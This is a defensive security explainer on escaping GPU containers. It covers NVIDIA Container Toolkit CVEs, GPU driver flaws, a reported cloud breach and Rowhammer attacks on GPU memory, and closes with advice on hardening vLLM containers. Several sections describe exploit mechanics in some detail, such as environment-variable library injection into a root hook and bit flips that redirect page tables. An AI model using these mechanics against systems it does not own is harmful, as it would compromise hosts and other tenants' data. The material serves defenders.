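To escape a container, an attacker needs a flaw in something that connects it to the host, and the NVIDIA Container Toolkit has had several. The toolkit prepares containers to use the GPU, and its helper programs run as root on the host to do this. Three of the flaws, which NVIDIA fixed between September 2024 and July 2025, let an attacker who built a container image take over the host. All three worked while a container was starting, so an attacker who breaks into a running vLLM server normally can't use them.

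### What happens when a GPU container starts

An image contains settings as well as files, including environment variables and a default user account. Wiz and NVIDIA describe how Docker and the Toolkit turn an image into a running GPU container. Until version 1.18.0 of the Toolkit changed the default, the usual sequence was:

1. Docker combines the launch command and the image's settings into a description of the container, which covers its user account, environment variables and files.
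2. NVIDIA's runtime, a thin wrapper around the standard program runc, adds a hook to this description. A hook is a program that runs at a set point during startup.
3. runc creates the container's namespaces and file system, then runs the hook. No program from the image has started yet.
4. The hook reads in the description which GPUs the container should get. It calls another helper, which puts the GPUs' device files and the host's driver libraries into the container.
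5. runc applies the remaining restrictions and starts the server.

The helper in step 4 runs on the host, before many of the container's restrictions are in force. On the host, the container's file system is an ordinary directory several levels below the root directory. The image's author chose its contents, which can include symbolic links (files that redirect a program to another path). A link to `/` takes a program inside the container to the container's own root directory, but it takes the helper to the host's root directory if the helper follows the link without adjusting it.

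So the helper handles untrusted files with privileges that whoever built the image doesn't have, which is the confused deputy problem again. It has to check every path and setting that comes from the image, and the result of each check must still be true when the helper acts on it.

On Kubernetes, teams often install the Toolkit through NVIDIA's GPU Operator, which also manages the driver, so the flaws below affected both products. The GPU Operator needs access to the host's files and devices and permission to load kernel modules, so NVIDIA advises allowing only administrators into the part of the cluster where it runs.

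### CVE-2024-0132: a path that changed after the check

All three flaws involve CUDA forward compatibility, a feature that lets an image with newer CUDA libraries run on a host with an older driver. The image includes compatibility libraries, which the Toolkit previously mounted in the container's standard library directory. Mounting makes a file or directory appear at a second location. Forward compatibility is useful because upgrading the driver on a production machine can take a long time, but the feature requires a privileged program on the host to handle files that the image's author chose.

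The Toolkit first listed these libraries and worked out a path for each that stayed inside the container. It then mounted them one by one without checking that the paths still led to the same files, although each mount changed the file system. Wiz built an image in which the first mount replaced the directory that held the second library. The second library's path had led to an ordinary file during the check but now led to a link out of the container, so the Toolkit mounted the host's whole file system instead of the library.

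This is a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw. Attacks on such flaws often need luck, because another program has to make a change in the short interval between the check and the use. Here the Toolkit's own mounts made the change, in a predictable order. OSV's *CVE-2024-0132* (2024) gives the flaw a severity score of 8.3. That score is based on the attack being complex, so it probably understates how easy the attack was for someone who knew the method.

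At first, the attacker could only read the host's files, because the Toolkit mounted them read-only. Read access alone could expose passwords and other customers' data. But a read-only mount doesn't stop a program from connecting to a socket that appears as a file, and Docker accepts commands through such a socket. Wiz used Docker's socket to start a second container in privileged mode and gained full control of the host.

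Docker's socket is normally open only to root and one group of users, so an ordinary account in the container would have had trouble with this last step. But the image's author can make root the default account, so this restriction helps only if the operator overrides that default with an ordinary account at launch.

Version 1.16.2 of the Toolkit fixed the flaw by skipping directories and symbolic links when mounting libraries, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*. *High Severity Vulnerability in NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2024), an alert from the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, also lists GPU Operator versions up to 24.6.1 as vulnerable.

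### CVE-2025-23359: the fix that left the race open

The first fix worked only if a file that was safe when the Toolkit checked it was still safe a moment later. Yupeng (2025) reported in *CVE-2025-23359* that an attacker could bypass the fix with a race condition and shared volumes, which are directories that several containers can use at once. Presumably one container swapped a file in the shared volume just after the Toolkit had checked it for another container. As before, the host's directories appeared in the container, read-only.

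Lei Wang discovered that the first fix was incomplete. Trend Micro's *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data* also describes it as incomplete. Wiz had held back its technical account because NVIDIA's own security team had noticed the problem. NVIDIA published the new flaw on 12 February 2025, four and a half months after the original. Operators who had installed the first fix promptly were vulnerable for all of that time.

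The second fix, in version 1.17.4, was sturdier because it stopped mounting the image's compatibility libraries by default rather than adding another check. This could break applications that relied on those libraries, so NVIDIA added a setting that restores the old behavior. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23359* (2025), which carries NVIDIA's text, warns that this setting also removes the protection. As a safer alternative, it suggests an environment variable that tells programs inside the container where to find the libraries, so that nothing on the host has to mount them.

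NVIDIA fixed related flaws in the same months. In one, links that the Toolkit created during startup could point outside the container (CVE-2024-0134). Another let a crafted image modify a program on the host, according to GCVE's *CVE-2024-0135* (2025).

### CVE-2025-23266: a helper that ran the image's code

Version 1.17.5 soon restored forward compatibility through a new hook. On 17 May 2025, at the Pwn2Own contest in Berlin, Wiz reported a way to attack that hook. Its *NVIDIAScape* describes the attack.

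The new hook ran at a different point in the startup sequence from the old one. A hook that runs at that point without its own environment variables inherits the container's, which the image's author can set. NVIDIA had given the hook none, apparently assuming it would run in a clean environment. An attacker could therefore set a standard Linux variable that makes a program load an extra library before it does anything else. Because the hook ran from the container's directory, it could find the attacker's library there and load it into a process with root privileges on the host.

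This attack was simpler than the earlier two. The attacker needed a malicious library and a three-line Dockerfile, and gained control of the host immediately, without going through Docker's socket. NVIDIA scores the flaw 9.0.

Version 1.17.8 sets an environment variable for each hook, which stops the hook from inheriting the image's variables. The new variable only controls debugging messages, and its value doesn't affect security. NVIDIA's release notes list the change as an added debugging variable and don't mention the flaw, so an operator who relied on them to choose updates could easily have skipped this one. Operators who couldn't upgrade could turn the hook off. The same release fixed CVE-2025-23267, a flaw in which another hook followed links supplied by the image, according to Tenable's *NVIDIA Container Toolkit < 1.17.8 Multiple Vulnerabilities (July 2025)*.

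The sources disagree about which version of the GPU Operator fixes the flaw. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), NVIDIA's own record, lists versions up to 25.3.0 as vulnerable, which makes 25.3.1 the fixed version. Wiz lists 25.3.1 as vulnerable too, and GitLab's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) gives 25.3.2 as the fix. Administrators can avoid relying on either version number by checking that each machine has Toolkit 1.17.8 or later.

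Despite the score, it is unclear how many installations were open to attack. Upwind, a security company, argues that the attack needs several specific conditions and that most AI workloads are probably safe. In *NVIDIA Container Escape CVE 2025-23266 (aka NVIDIAEscape)*, the blogger kidbomb reproduced the attack on version 1.17.7 after changing a setting to make the vulnerable hook run. This supports Upwind's argument for 1.17.7, which used a different method by default. But NVIDIA introduced that setting in 1.17.7, and the hook seems to have been on by default in 1.17.5 and 1.17.6.

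### The same kind of flaw in 2026

On 1 July 2026 NVIDIA published CVE-2026-24260, another race between a check and a use. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) gives it a score of 8.5 and lists GPU Operator versions up to 26.3.1 as affected. An attacker with only low privileges may be able to run code and gain higher privileges. NVIDIA hasn't explained which files or settings are involved, so it's unclear how closely the flaw resembles the earlier ones.

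Version 1.19.1 of the Toolkit contains the fix, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260*, which offers no workaround. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for 1.19.1 again mention no security fix. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) shows no known exploitation on the day of publication.

Almost every container relies on runc, with or without a GPU, so its code has had far more scrutiny than NVIDIA's, yet it contained much the same mistake. In 2025 runc's maintainers fixed three flaws that each allowed a full escape. One was in how runc hid sensitive files from a container. It covered each file with the container's own copy of `/dev/null`, a harmless device file, and if an attacker had replaced that copy with a link, runc mounted whatever the link pointed to and made it writable.

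### What the Container Device Interface changes

The Container Device Interface (CDI) is an open format for describing what a container needs to use a device. For a GPU, the description lists the device files and driver libraries to add. Docker, Podman or another container program reads the description and adds them, so most of the work doesn't require a separate NVIDIA helper.

The Toolkit has used CDI by default since version 1.18.0, and the GPU Operator since version 25.10.0, according to NVIDIA's *Container Device Interface (CDI) and Node Resource Interface (NRI) Plugin Support*. The older method still works, but NVIDIA has deprecated it. On a machine that uses only CDI, operators can leave out the old runtime hook, according to NVIDIA's *Support for Container Device Interface*.

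CDI avoids the code behind the first two flaws, but it didn't protect against the third:

| Flaw | Score | Last vulnerable Toolkit | Fixed in | Did CDI avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | 8.3 | 1.16.1 | 1.16.2 | Yes |
| CVE-2025-23359 | 8.3 | 1.17.3 | 1.17.4 | Yes |
| CVE-2025-23266 | 9.0 | 1.17.7 | 1.17.8 | No |
| CVE-2026-24260 | 8.5 | 1.19.0 | 1.19.1 | Not stated |

In versions before 1.17.5, CVE-2025-23266 affected only machines that used CDI. Yupeng had recommended CDI as an alternative to upgrading. An operator who followed that advice and stayed on 1.17.3 avoided the February flaw but was exposed to CVE-2025-23266, which NVIDIA disclosed in July.

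CDI didn't help because its descriptions can also contain hooks. Version 1.20.1 of the Toolkit still has one hook that updates the container's index of libraries and another that creates links, and both work on files from the image during startup. NVIDIA has made these hooks safer, for instance by running the first in isolated namespaces since version 1.17.7. A malicious image therefore has much less privileged code to attack, but it can still attack some.

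CDI also changes how a container requests GPUs on Kubernetes. Under the older method, setting the environment variable `NVIDIA_VISIBLE_DEVICES` could give a container GPUs that Kubernetes had not allocated to it. With the GPU Operator's current defaults, the variable works only if the pod's configuration also selects NVIDIA's runtime, so an image can't get extra GPUs just by setting it. NVIDIA recommends the variable only for management tools such as monitoring agents.

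### Controlling an image and controlling a running server

The Toolkit runs when a container starts, and whoever controls the image decides what it finds. It has already finished by the time an attacker breaks into vLLM through a malicious video. The attacker can change environment variables for programs they start, but not those Docker passes to a hook on the host. They also can't make the host start a new container unless they find credentials that allow it.

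Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025) states that an attacker must first be able to run low-privileged code on the target. For CVE-2025-23266, the attacker must be able to launch a container or supply the image for one. Running code inside an existing container is not enough. A GPU cloud customer can meet this requirement by using the service as intended.

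Restarts may be an exception for the two flaws that involved mounted files. Docker keeps a container's altered files when it restarts the same container, and the Toolkit runs again at each start. An intruder with root in the container could in principle have planted files to exploit a vulnerable Toolkit and waited for a restart. This is an inference from how Docker works, not a published attack. Running the server under an ordinary account, or starting a fresh container instead of restarting the old one, would normally prevent it.

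In three common situations, a Toolkit flaw also puts an inference server at risk even though the server's own image is clean or an intruder has only ordinary access.

**Shared hosts.** Suppose a provider rents out the eight GPUs of one machine to eight customers, each in a separate container. A customer who launches a malicious image can take over the host and read the other seven customers' models and prompts, even if their servers have no flaws and sit behind a firewall. If the provider instead gives each customer a virtual machine, an attacker who escapes the container reaches only their own virtual machine, unless the virtual machine also has a flaw.

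An attacker may get a malicious image into a company by breaking into its image registry or by persuading a developer to try a useful-looking build of vLLM. The attacker would already control the inference server because the image contains the server's code. The Toolkit flaw extends that control to the host and everything else on it. Wiz therefore advises companies to prioritize patching machines that run public or untrusted images, whether or not those machines face the internet.

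An intruder in a running server may find a token that can start containers in the cluster or upload images to the company's registry. If the token can start containers and the cluster allows privileged ones, the intruder can start one and may not need a Toolkit flaw. The flaw matters more in a cluster that forbids privileged containers, because an ordinary-looking GPU container would be enough to exploit it. If the token can upload images, the intruder can replace an image and wait for the company to launch it. The company can prevent this by launching images by their digest, a fingerprint of the exact contents, instead of by name.

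### Is the risk systemic?

Wiz calls CVE-2025-23266 a "systemic risk to the AI ecosystem" because so many cloud services depend on the Toolkit. This is a fair description for services that run different customers' containers on the same host, since one flaw can affect many providers at once and a single malicious customer is enough to exploit it at each. Wiz also found several cloud providers where an earlier flaw, CVE-2024-0132, was exploitable. In some cases, an attacker could have taken over a whole Kubernetes cluster shared by several customers. Wiz doesn't name these providers or say how many there were, but its findings are much better evidence than a count of installations.

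Wiz's best-known figure is weaker evidence. Wiz analyzed more than 100,000 public cloud environments and estimated that about 37% could be vulnerable to CVE-2025-23266, according to SC Media. The estimate appears to measure how common the vulnerable software was. It doesn't show in how many of these environments an outsider could supply an image, which an attack requires. Many of them probably belong to companies that run only their own images on their own machines.

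The Toolkit flaws give a company like that, with a single vLLM server, a reason to upgrade and to control where its images come from, but they add little to the danger of a malicious request. There is no sign so far that criminals have used them. CISA recorded no exploitation of CVE-2025-23266 when NVIDIA published it, and only a proof of concept for CVE-2025-23359 in April 2025. But successful escapes can be hard to notice, and a provider that found one would have little reason to announce it.

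## Can code on the GPU take over the host through the driver or the memory?

Code on the GPU can take over the host under certain conditions. The Toolkit flaws work only while a container starts, so an intruder in a running inference server normally can't use them. The intruder can still send commands to the GPU driver in the host's kernel and run programs on the GPU.

If the driver mishandles a command, the intruder may gain control of the host's kernel. In December 2026, a South Korean cloud company reported that attackers had exploited driver flaws on its machines. A program on the GPU can also reach the host by disturbing the GPU's memory chips. Researchers have done this on several workstation cards, but not on the data-center GPUs that usually run large models.

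### Why the driver accepts commands from any account

*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the driver submits each program's work to the GPU, moves its data to and from the host and decides which memory the program may use. The driver accepts requests from ordinary accounts as well as root, because otherwise every GPU program would have to run as root. It relies on checking each request.

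These checks are hard to get right. A request to open a file contains little more than a name and some options, but a request to the GPU driver can contain sizes, memory addresses and references to objects that earlier requests created. Several threads can also send requests at once. If the driver accepts a wrong size, or uses an object that another thread has just deleted, it can overwrite kernel memory. Such a mistake can give an attacker root on the host, even from an ordinary account in a container.

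Phones have the same problem. Lin and colleagues cite earlier research showing that flaws in the drivers for Arm's Mali and Qualcomm's Adreno GPUs let unprivileged apps corrupt kernel memory.

### What 98 vulnerabilities in one bulletin show

NVIDIA's security bulletin for September 2026 listed 98 driver vulnerabilities, 63 of them rated high. ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026) lists five high-severity flaws in the Linux and Windows driver that were published on 30 September. Most of them allow code execution and privilege escalation.

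Under CVSS, a container escape through the driver would normally count as high, not critical, so an operator who rushes to fix only critical flaws would leave it unpatched.

The total is a poor measure of risk, though, because an attacker needs only one flaw that works. It also doesn't show how many of the flaws affect Linux servers, how many can be reached by code in a container, or how many can be exploited reliably. A long list doesn't show that the driver is getting worse, and TGI could be unsafe despite its short one.

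The count does show that a fully updated driver in August 2026 still contained dozens of serious flaws. The current driver very probably contains some too.

Installing a new vLLM image doesn't fix any of these driver vulnerabilities. The operator has to update the driver on the host, which normally requires stopping every GPU program there. This is a good reason to schedule regular driver updates instead of waiting until a serious vulnerability makes the news.

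### The break-in at NHN Cloud

On 6 December 2026, NHN Cloud, one of South Korea's largest cloud providers, disclosed that attackers had exploited flaws in NVIDIA GPU drivers at its Gwangju site, the country's National AI Data Center. Faisal (2026), in *Hackers Breach South Korea's National AI Data Center*, reports that the site serves around 200 institutions and commercial clients.

According to ThreatRoundup, the company confirmed that the attackers had breached containers and a hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart) and had installed malware. The company logged the first intrusion attempt on 29 November. It also found that some customers' virtual machines on a compromised hypervisor had communicated with outside addresses.

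NHN Cloud blocked the attackers' addresses, disabled the API of a compromised management tool and reported the incident to the Korea Internet & Security Agency. It has not confirmed that personal data left its systems, but it is sending data leak notices to affected customers.

KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* (2026) points out that NHN Cloud hasn't named the driver, its version or a CVE identifier. The attackers may have used one of the flaws from September, in which case an update would have stopped them, or one that NVIDIA didn't yet know about. NHN Cloud was also still working out when the breach took place. It isn't known what was running in the containers, so there is no evidence either way about whether an inference server was involved.

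Accounts of the company's notice also differ on what the driver flaw let attackers do. KBY Technologies reports that the attacker used it to reach a container and then moved on to hypervisors. According to a summary from Chinese state television, relayed in *英伟达GPU被曝存在漏洞* by the news site 钛媒体, the attackers used the flaws to break into the hypervisor.

The Chinese version is easier to explain. A driver flaw normally helps someone who can already run code on the machine, by letting them escape a container. The attackers could have gained that initial access by renting a container, exploiting an application or stealing credentials. The compromised management tool might fit with stolen credentials, but that is a guess. Flaws in NVIDIA's software for sharing a GPU between virtual machines could also explain how they reached the hypervisor.

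Despite these gaps, the case is important evidence because a provider has stated that attackers used GPU driver flaws against its production machines, while the Toolkit escapes have no known victims.

### How Rowhammer flips bits

Rowhammer is an attack on memory chips. Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), which both CPUs and GPUs use, stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell and arranges the cells in rows. To read a cell, the chip has to activate its whole row. If a program makes the chip rapidly activate one row many thousands of times, charge leaks from cells in the neighboring rows, and some of their bits change.

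The charge also leaks slowly by itself, so the chip refreshes each row regularly, every 32 milliseconds in the GDDR6 memory of many GPUs. An attacker has to cause enough leakage between two refreshes. On the four cards in a later study, this took a minimum of 12,300 to 15,800 activations, depending on the card.

Permission checks don't stop the attack, because the attacker's program accesses only memory it owns and never reads or writes the row in which the bits change.

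Modern chips have a defense that detects frequently activated rows and refreshes their neighbors early. It can track only a limited number of rows, so attackers also activate many decoy rows to keep it from tracking the rows next to their target.

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to flip bits on a separate NVIDIA graphics card. They produced up to eight flips across four banks (independently operated sections of a memory chip) on an RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory. Changing bits in a model's weights lowered its accuracy by up to 80%. The attack corrupted another program's data but gave them no access to the host.

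### Why one flipped bit in a page table matters

To get further, an attacker has to change the page tables, which control access to memory. GPU programs use virtual addresses, which the GPU looks up in a page table to find the physical locations. Each entry contains the number of a page, a small block of memory. The driver gives every process its own page tables and normally prevents the process from writing to them. This keeps the process out of other processes' memory.

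NVIDIA GPUs store these tables in the same GPU memory as everything else, so Rowhammer can damage them too. Suppose an entry contains page number 3,000, and an attacker flips the bit worth 4,096, changing the number to 7,096. With 4 KB pages, the attacker's address now points 4,096 × 4 KB, or 16 MB, further into memory. The GPU allows the access because the entry looks valid.

If that location holds someone else's data, the attacker can read or change one page of it. The attacker gains far more if it holds another of their own page tables, because they can then rewrite its entries at will to reach any location in the GPU's memory.

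For this, the attacker has to get one page table placed on a cell that is known to flip, and another placed where the damaged entry will point. Lin and colleagues worked out where the driver puts new page tables. They could also tell, without special permission, when the driver had created one, because memory access was briefly delayed.

A page table entry also records whether the page is in the GPU's memory or the host's, because GPUs routinely fetch data from the host's memory. The attacker can change this part of an entry to make the GPU read or write the host's memory.

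### How GPUBreach got past the IOMMU

The IOMMU is the hardware that limits which parts of the host's memory a device can access, so it determines how much an attacker can reach through the GPU. If it is off, the GPU can reach all of the host's memory, including the kernel's record of which account each process belongs to. An attacker who finds their own process in that record can change its account to root.

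If the IOMMU is on, the GPU can reach only the areas of host memory that the driver has opened to it. GPUBreach attacked the driver from inside those areas, which the GPU uses to send messages to the driver. The driver trusted parts of these messages because only the GPU's own firmware was supposed to write them. Lin and colleagues forged a message with a false length, which made the driver copy too much data and overwrite its own records. This let the researchers change kernel memory and open a root shell on the host.

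Researchers found dozens of places where the driver uses data from the GPU without checking it. In some of these places, NVIDIA's programmers had written checks, but only debugging versions of the driver include them. vLLM's security check in an `assert` statement had a similar weakness.

With the IOMMU on, this attack needs driver bugs as well as weak memory chips. NVIDIA can fix the bugs with a software update, but it can't fix the chips in cards already in use. The IOMMU therefore still gives operators some protection, even though GPUBreach got past it.

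Lin and colleagues ran the attack on an RTX A6000 from an ordinary account, with error-correcting memory off. They first searched six memory banks for weak cells and found 34 bit flips, nine of them in useful positions. The search took 21 hours, or about 2.3 hours for each useful flip (rounded up to three in the paper). They then took control of the GPU's memory in 17 seconds on average.

The step that redirects a page table entry to the attacker's own memory worked in 44% of 50 tries, so an attacker needs about 2.3 tries on average (1 / 0.44). The 44% applies only to this step. The paper demonstrates root access but gives no success rate for it. It also assumes that the attacker has already learned where the kernel is in memory by some other means, which earlier research has shown to be possible.

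The conference's reviewers noted that Lin and colleagues had flipped bits and completed the attack on only one GPU. On a laptop RTX 3080 and an L4, a server card, the researchers simulated the flips and then attacked the driver successfully. These tests show that the driver's flaws can be exploited on those cards if bits flip, but not that an attacker can flip bits in their memory.

An attacker who shares a GPU with an inference server may be able to steal model weights without taking over the host. GPUBreach also copied the weights of language models with about 7 billion parameters out of GPU memory. A full copy took about a minute and a half and was enough to identify each model's family.

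### GDDRHammer and GeForge need the IOMMU off

Two other teams independently found ways to attack GPU page tables. Hu, Brown and colleagues built GDDRHammer, and Wan, Guo and colleagues built GeForge. All three teams presented their work at the same security conference in 2026.

GDDRHammer corrupts the last level of the page tables, while GeForge corrupts the directory one level above, which points to those tables. According to *GPU Memory Exploits*, a website about the two attacks, both gain the same ability to read and write GPU and host memory, though Tom's Hardware presents GeForge as a deeper compromise.

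GeForge works only when the IOMMU is disabled. Positive Technologies' *Rowhammer vs. Nvidia GPUs* states that both GeForge and GDDRHammer have this requirement. Tom's Hardware misleadingly writes that GeForge works "even when IOMMU is disabled", as if that made the attack harder.

Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) quotes a report that the feature is off by default in BIOS settings, which a computer reads before its operating system starts. Defaults vary between machines, so operators need to check their own hosts.

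The published flip counts are also hard to compare, because a total depends partly on how much memory the team tested. Tom's Hardware gives 1,171 flips for GeForge on an RTX 3060 and 202 on an RTX A6000. The next table uses flips per gigabyte on the A6000, from a comparison in *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026). At GeForge's rate of 18 flips per gigabyte, 202 flips would correspond to about 11 GB of tested memory.

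| Attack | Flips per GB | Error correction | IOMMU | Furthest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Off | Not relevant | Damaged model weights |
| GeForge | 18 | Off | Off | Root on the host |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Off | On | Root on the host |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Off | Off | Full access to the host's memory |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | On for the final attack | On or off, depending on the error | Root on the host |

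GDDRHammer got more flips than the other early attacks partly because it activated the rows on both sides of its target. GeForge's low rate is more surprising, since GeForge describes a pattern that should activate the important rows more often than the decoys. GPUThor suggests that the GPU merged many of these repeated accesses into one, which would have removed the advantage. This explanation fits the counts and GPUThor's timing tests, but it is an inference about another paper's attack.

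### How GPUThor defeated error correction

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores extra bits that let the GPU detect and repair errors. On the A6000, each group of 16 bytes appears to have one extra byte. The code can correct one wrong bit in a group and can detect two, but not correct them. Three wrong bits may be indistinguishable from a single error in a different bit, in which case the GPU flips that fourth, correct bit and continues with bad data.

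Earlier attacks flipped so few bits that two or three flips were very unlikely to fall in the same 16 bytes, so ECC stopped those attacks. GPUThor made such combinations common enough to use. It kept the GPU from merging repeated accesses and activated the rows next to its target far more often than the decoy rows. With ECC off, it produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. By comparison, an established attack on CPU memory reached 550,000.

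The extra flips also made the attack much faster. Using GPUHammer's method, Lin and colleagues needed almost 22 hours on the A6000 to find a usable flip and take control of the GPU's memory. With GPUThor, this took 1.1 minutes on the A6000 and at most 1.2 minutes on any of the four cards.

They then turned ECC on, which they could do only on the A6000 because the other three cards belonged to a cloud provider that didn't allow it. In four memory banks, they caused 94 errors that the GPU detected but couldn't correct, and one silent error with three flipped bits. The silent error and 26 of the others were in positions suitable for attacking page tables.

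When the GPU detects an error, it stops every program, but the shutdown takes about 10 milliseconds, and the attacker's program can still use the damaged entry during that time. The researchers needed less than 1 millisecond to make their process root on the host, and it remained root after the GPU had crashed. This version of the attack works only if the IOMMU is off. With the IOMMU on, the attack has to take a longer route through the driver, which can't be completed in 10 milliseconds.

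The silent error doesn't stop the GPU, so the researchers had time to use GPUBreach's method and became root with both ECC and the IOMMU on. Preparation took about four days, and the attack itself gained control of memory in under two minutes. As with GPUBreach, the attacker started with an ordinary account and permission to run GPU programs.

The result with both protections on depends on one silent error on one card. The error may not be a fluke, since the four banks searched make up only about half a gigabyte of the card's 48 GB. An attacker could search the rest, though that would take much longer, and the other banks may be more or less prone to errors.

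With ECC on, it is much easier to shut the GPU down than to take over the host. GPUThor caused roughly one uncorrectable error an hour on the A6000. Each error kills all programs on the GPU and requires a reset. If a cloud provider needed 0.3 hours for each repair, the machine would be down for about 5.5 hours a day.

After each such error, the GPU also replaces the damaged row with one of the eight spares in its bank. The researchers used up one bank's spares within 18 hours, after which the card qualified as defective under NVIDIA's replacement policy.

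### What an intruder in an inference server would need

All of these attacks require the attacker to run their own GPU code and choose exactly which memory it accesses. They don't work through prompts, because someone who sends a request to vLLM only supplies text for the server's own GPU programs to process. An outsider would first need to exploit a flaw such as the one in vLLM's video decoder.

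After that, removing root, capabilities or system calls from the container does little against Rowhammer, because reading the GPU's memory doesn't require them. These restrictions may still block some supporting steps, such as finding where the kernel is in memory.

A busy inference server could hinder the attack. GPUBreach has to fill the GPU's memory before it can control where page tables go, and it needs several gigabytes of its own. In the tests that copied model weights, the victim's model used about 16 GB of the card's 48 GB. vLLM normally reserves most of a GPU's memory for weights and the KV cache, which might not leave enough room. The attacker could stop the server, at the risk of being noticed, or use another GPU if the operator had attached one that the server didn't need.

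For most intruders, a stolen access token or a known driver flaw would be quicker than Rowhammer. Rowhammer is a greater danger where a provider rents out vulnerable cards by the container, because customers can run any GPU code for days without seeming suspicious.

### Are data-center GPUs vulnerable?

The largest models usually run on GPUs such as NVIDIA's A100 and H100, which use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) instead of GDDR6. *GPU Memory Exploits* states that the A100 and H100 are not currently affected. It attributes this to error correction inside the memory chips, which probably hides single bit flips, but warns that patterns causing several flips at once might get past it.

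The limited evidence from tests supports this. Researchers saw no bit flips on an A100 in 2025, and GPUThor found none on an A30, which also has HBM. GPUThor also found none on several cards with GDDR memory, including the RTX 4090 and the A10, L4 and L40, which are common in inference servers. So only some GPUs with GDDR6 are vulnerable.

The team tested only 1 GB of memory on each of these cards, using patterns it had developed for the vulnerable ones. The cards may have better defenses, or they may need a different pattern. A new attack can produce far more flips on the same card. On the A6000, the best known attack in 2025 produced 16 flips per gigabyte, and a year later GPUThor produced more than 7,000 times as many.

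The GPUBreach paper reports that NVIDIA's July 2025 security notice suggests the problem may affect data-center GPUs from the Ampere, Ada, Hopper and Blackwell generations. The H100 is a Hopper GPU.

### NVIDIA's response

The notice recommends turning on ECC as the main defense. Lin and colleagues reported GPUBreach on 11 November 2025 to NVIDIA, which replied that it might update the notice. After they reported GPUThor on 29 April 2026, NVIDIA asked them to keep the findings secret until 25 August, when it planned to publish a new notice.

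ECC stops the earlier attacks completely, and on the A6000 it raised GPUThor's preparation time from about a minute to days. The GPUThor paper says that attackers can "easily" bypass ECC, which is too strong because the attack took four days to prepare and the researchers have completed it on one card. ECC is worth turning on for any card known to be vulnerable, even though it takes up about 6% of the memory and can slow the GPU by up to 10%.

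Those drawbacks probably explain why some providers leave ECC off. GPUBreach reports that two cloud providers rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default. Customers who can't change the setting depend on the provider to turn it on.

ECC also helps operators notice an attack, because the GPU counts the errors it corrects, and a sudden rise on a healthy card is suspicious. But GPUThor reports that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then mostly stops increasing, so an operator who checks it only occasionally could miss an ongoing attack.

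## Which privileges can be removed from a serving container?

An operator can remove almost every privilege except access to the GPU driver. A vLLM server that runs one model on one machine doesn't need root, Linux capabilities, the host's shared memory or a cluster token. Once the model is on disk, the server doesn't need an internet connection either. Removing these privileges rarely keeps an attacker out of the server, but it greatly reduces what an attacker can do after getting in.

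vLLM's published Docker command for NVIDIA GPUs makes a good example. It runs the image `vllm/vllm-openai:latest` as root with `--gpus all` and `--ipc=host`, and mounts the operator's Hugging Face directory under /root. It also passes in an access token as `HF_TOKEN`, opens port 8000 and loads Qwen3-0.6B, a small model. The changes below turn this command into a hardened Kubernetes configuration.

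### The user account

Adding `--user 2000:0` starts the server under vLLM's ordinary account (user ID 2000, group 0). The operator then has to mount the Hugging Face directory under /home/vllm instead of /root. If the server downloads models itself, group 0 also needs write access to that directory on the host, or the download fails with a permission error.

The standard vLLM image supports running only as root or as user ID 2000 in group 0 (`2000:0`). To use any other user ID, as on OpenShift, the operator has to build the `vllm-openai-nonroot` variant, and the user must still belong to group 0. A startup script in this variant gives the unknown ID a name and a home directory.

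For Triton, the equivalent is `--user triton-server`. The operator has to make sure that this account can read the model repository.

### Privilege gain, capabilities and system calls

A process under an ordinary account can still become root by starting a program that always runs with root's rights, such as `su`. Docker's `no-new-privileges` option and Kubernetes' `allowPrivilegeEscalation: false` make the kernel ignore those rights. According to Kubernetes' *Configure a Security Context for a Pod or Container*, the Kubernetes setting can't protect a container that is privileged or has CAP_SYS_ADMIN.

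The `no-new-privileges` option is especially useful with vLLM's image. To support arbitrary user IDs, TheDuyIT made /etc/passwd, the container's list of accounts, writable by group 0, which includes vLLM's ordinary account. An intruder who can edit the list may be able to become root in the container through a program that relies on it. Nobody seems to have published such an attack on vLLM, but the option would block it without impairing the server.

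The flag `--cap-drop=ALL` removes all of the container's capabilities. A server running under an ordinary account starts without active capabilities, so the flag mainly restricts an intruder who later becomes root.

Servers with several GPUs may run better with the SYS_NICE capability. It allows the memory-placement calls that Docker normally restricts and that NCCL's newer method of sharing memory needs. NVIDIA says NCCL 2.26.5 and later fall back to /dev/shm if the newer method fails. With some older versions, the operator has to set `NCCL_CUMEM_HOST_ENABLE=0`. NVIDIA still recommends the newer method as more reliable but gives no figures, so it makes sense to start without SYS_NICE and add it only if tests show a benefit.

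Published examples often add capabilities without explaining them. An Oracle vLLM configuration adds IPC_LOCK, which lets a program lock data in memory. This can help with fast network cards, but the example uses a single GPU and probably doesn't need it.

Docker applies its seccomp filter by default, so the NVIDIA command needs no change to use it. Kubernetes normally runs containers without a filter unless the configuration requests one. An operator who moves a working Docker setup to Kubernetes can therefore lose the filter without noticing. Setting the seccomp profile to `RuntimeDefault` restores it.

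### A read-only file system

Docker's `--read-only` flag prevents writes to the container's own file system, including its list of accounts. vLLM then fails to start unless it can write its temporary files and caches elsewhere. Most of the locations that SorenDreano redirected are in the home directory by default, so the simplest fix is to mount one writable volume at /home/vllm and another at /tmp.

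These volumes bring back part of the risk, because an intruder can plant code in vLLM's compilation cache. Giving each new container an empty cache removes that code, but the server must then compile everything again.

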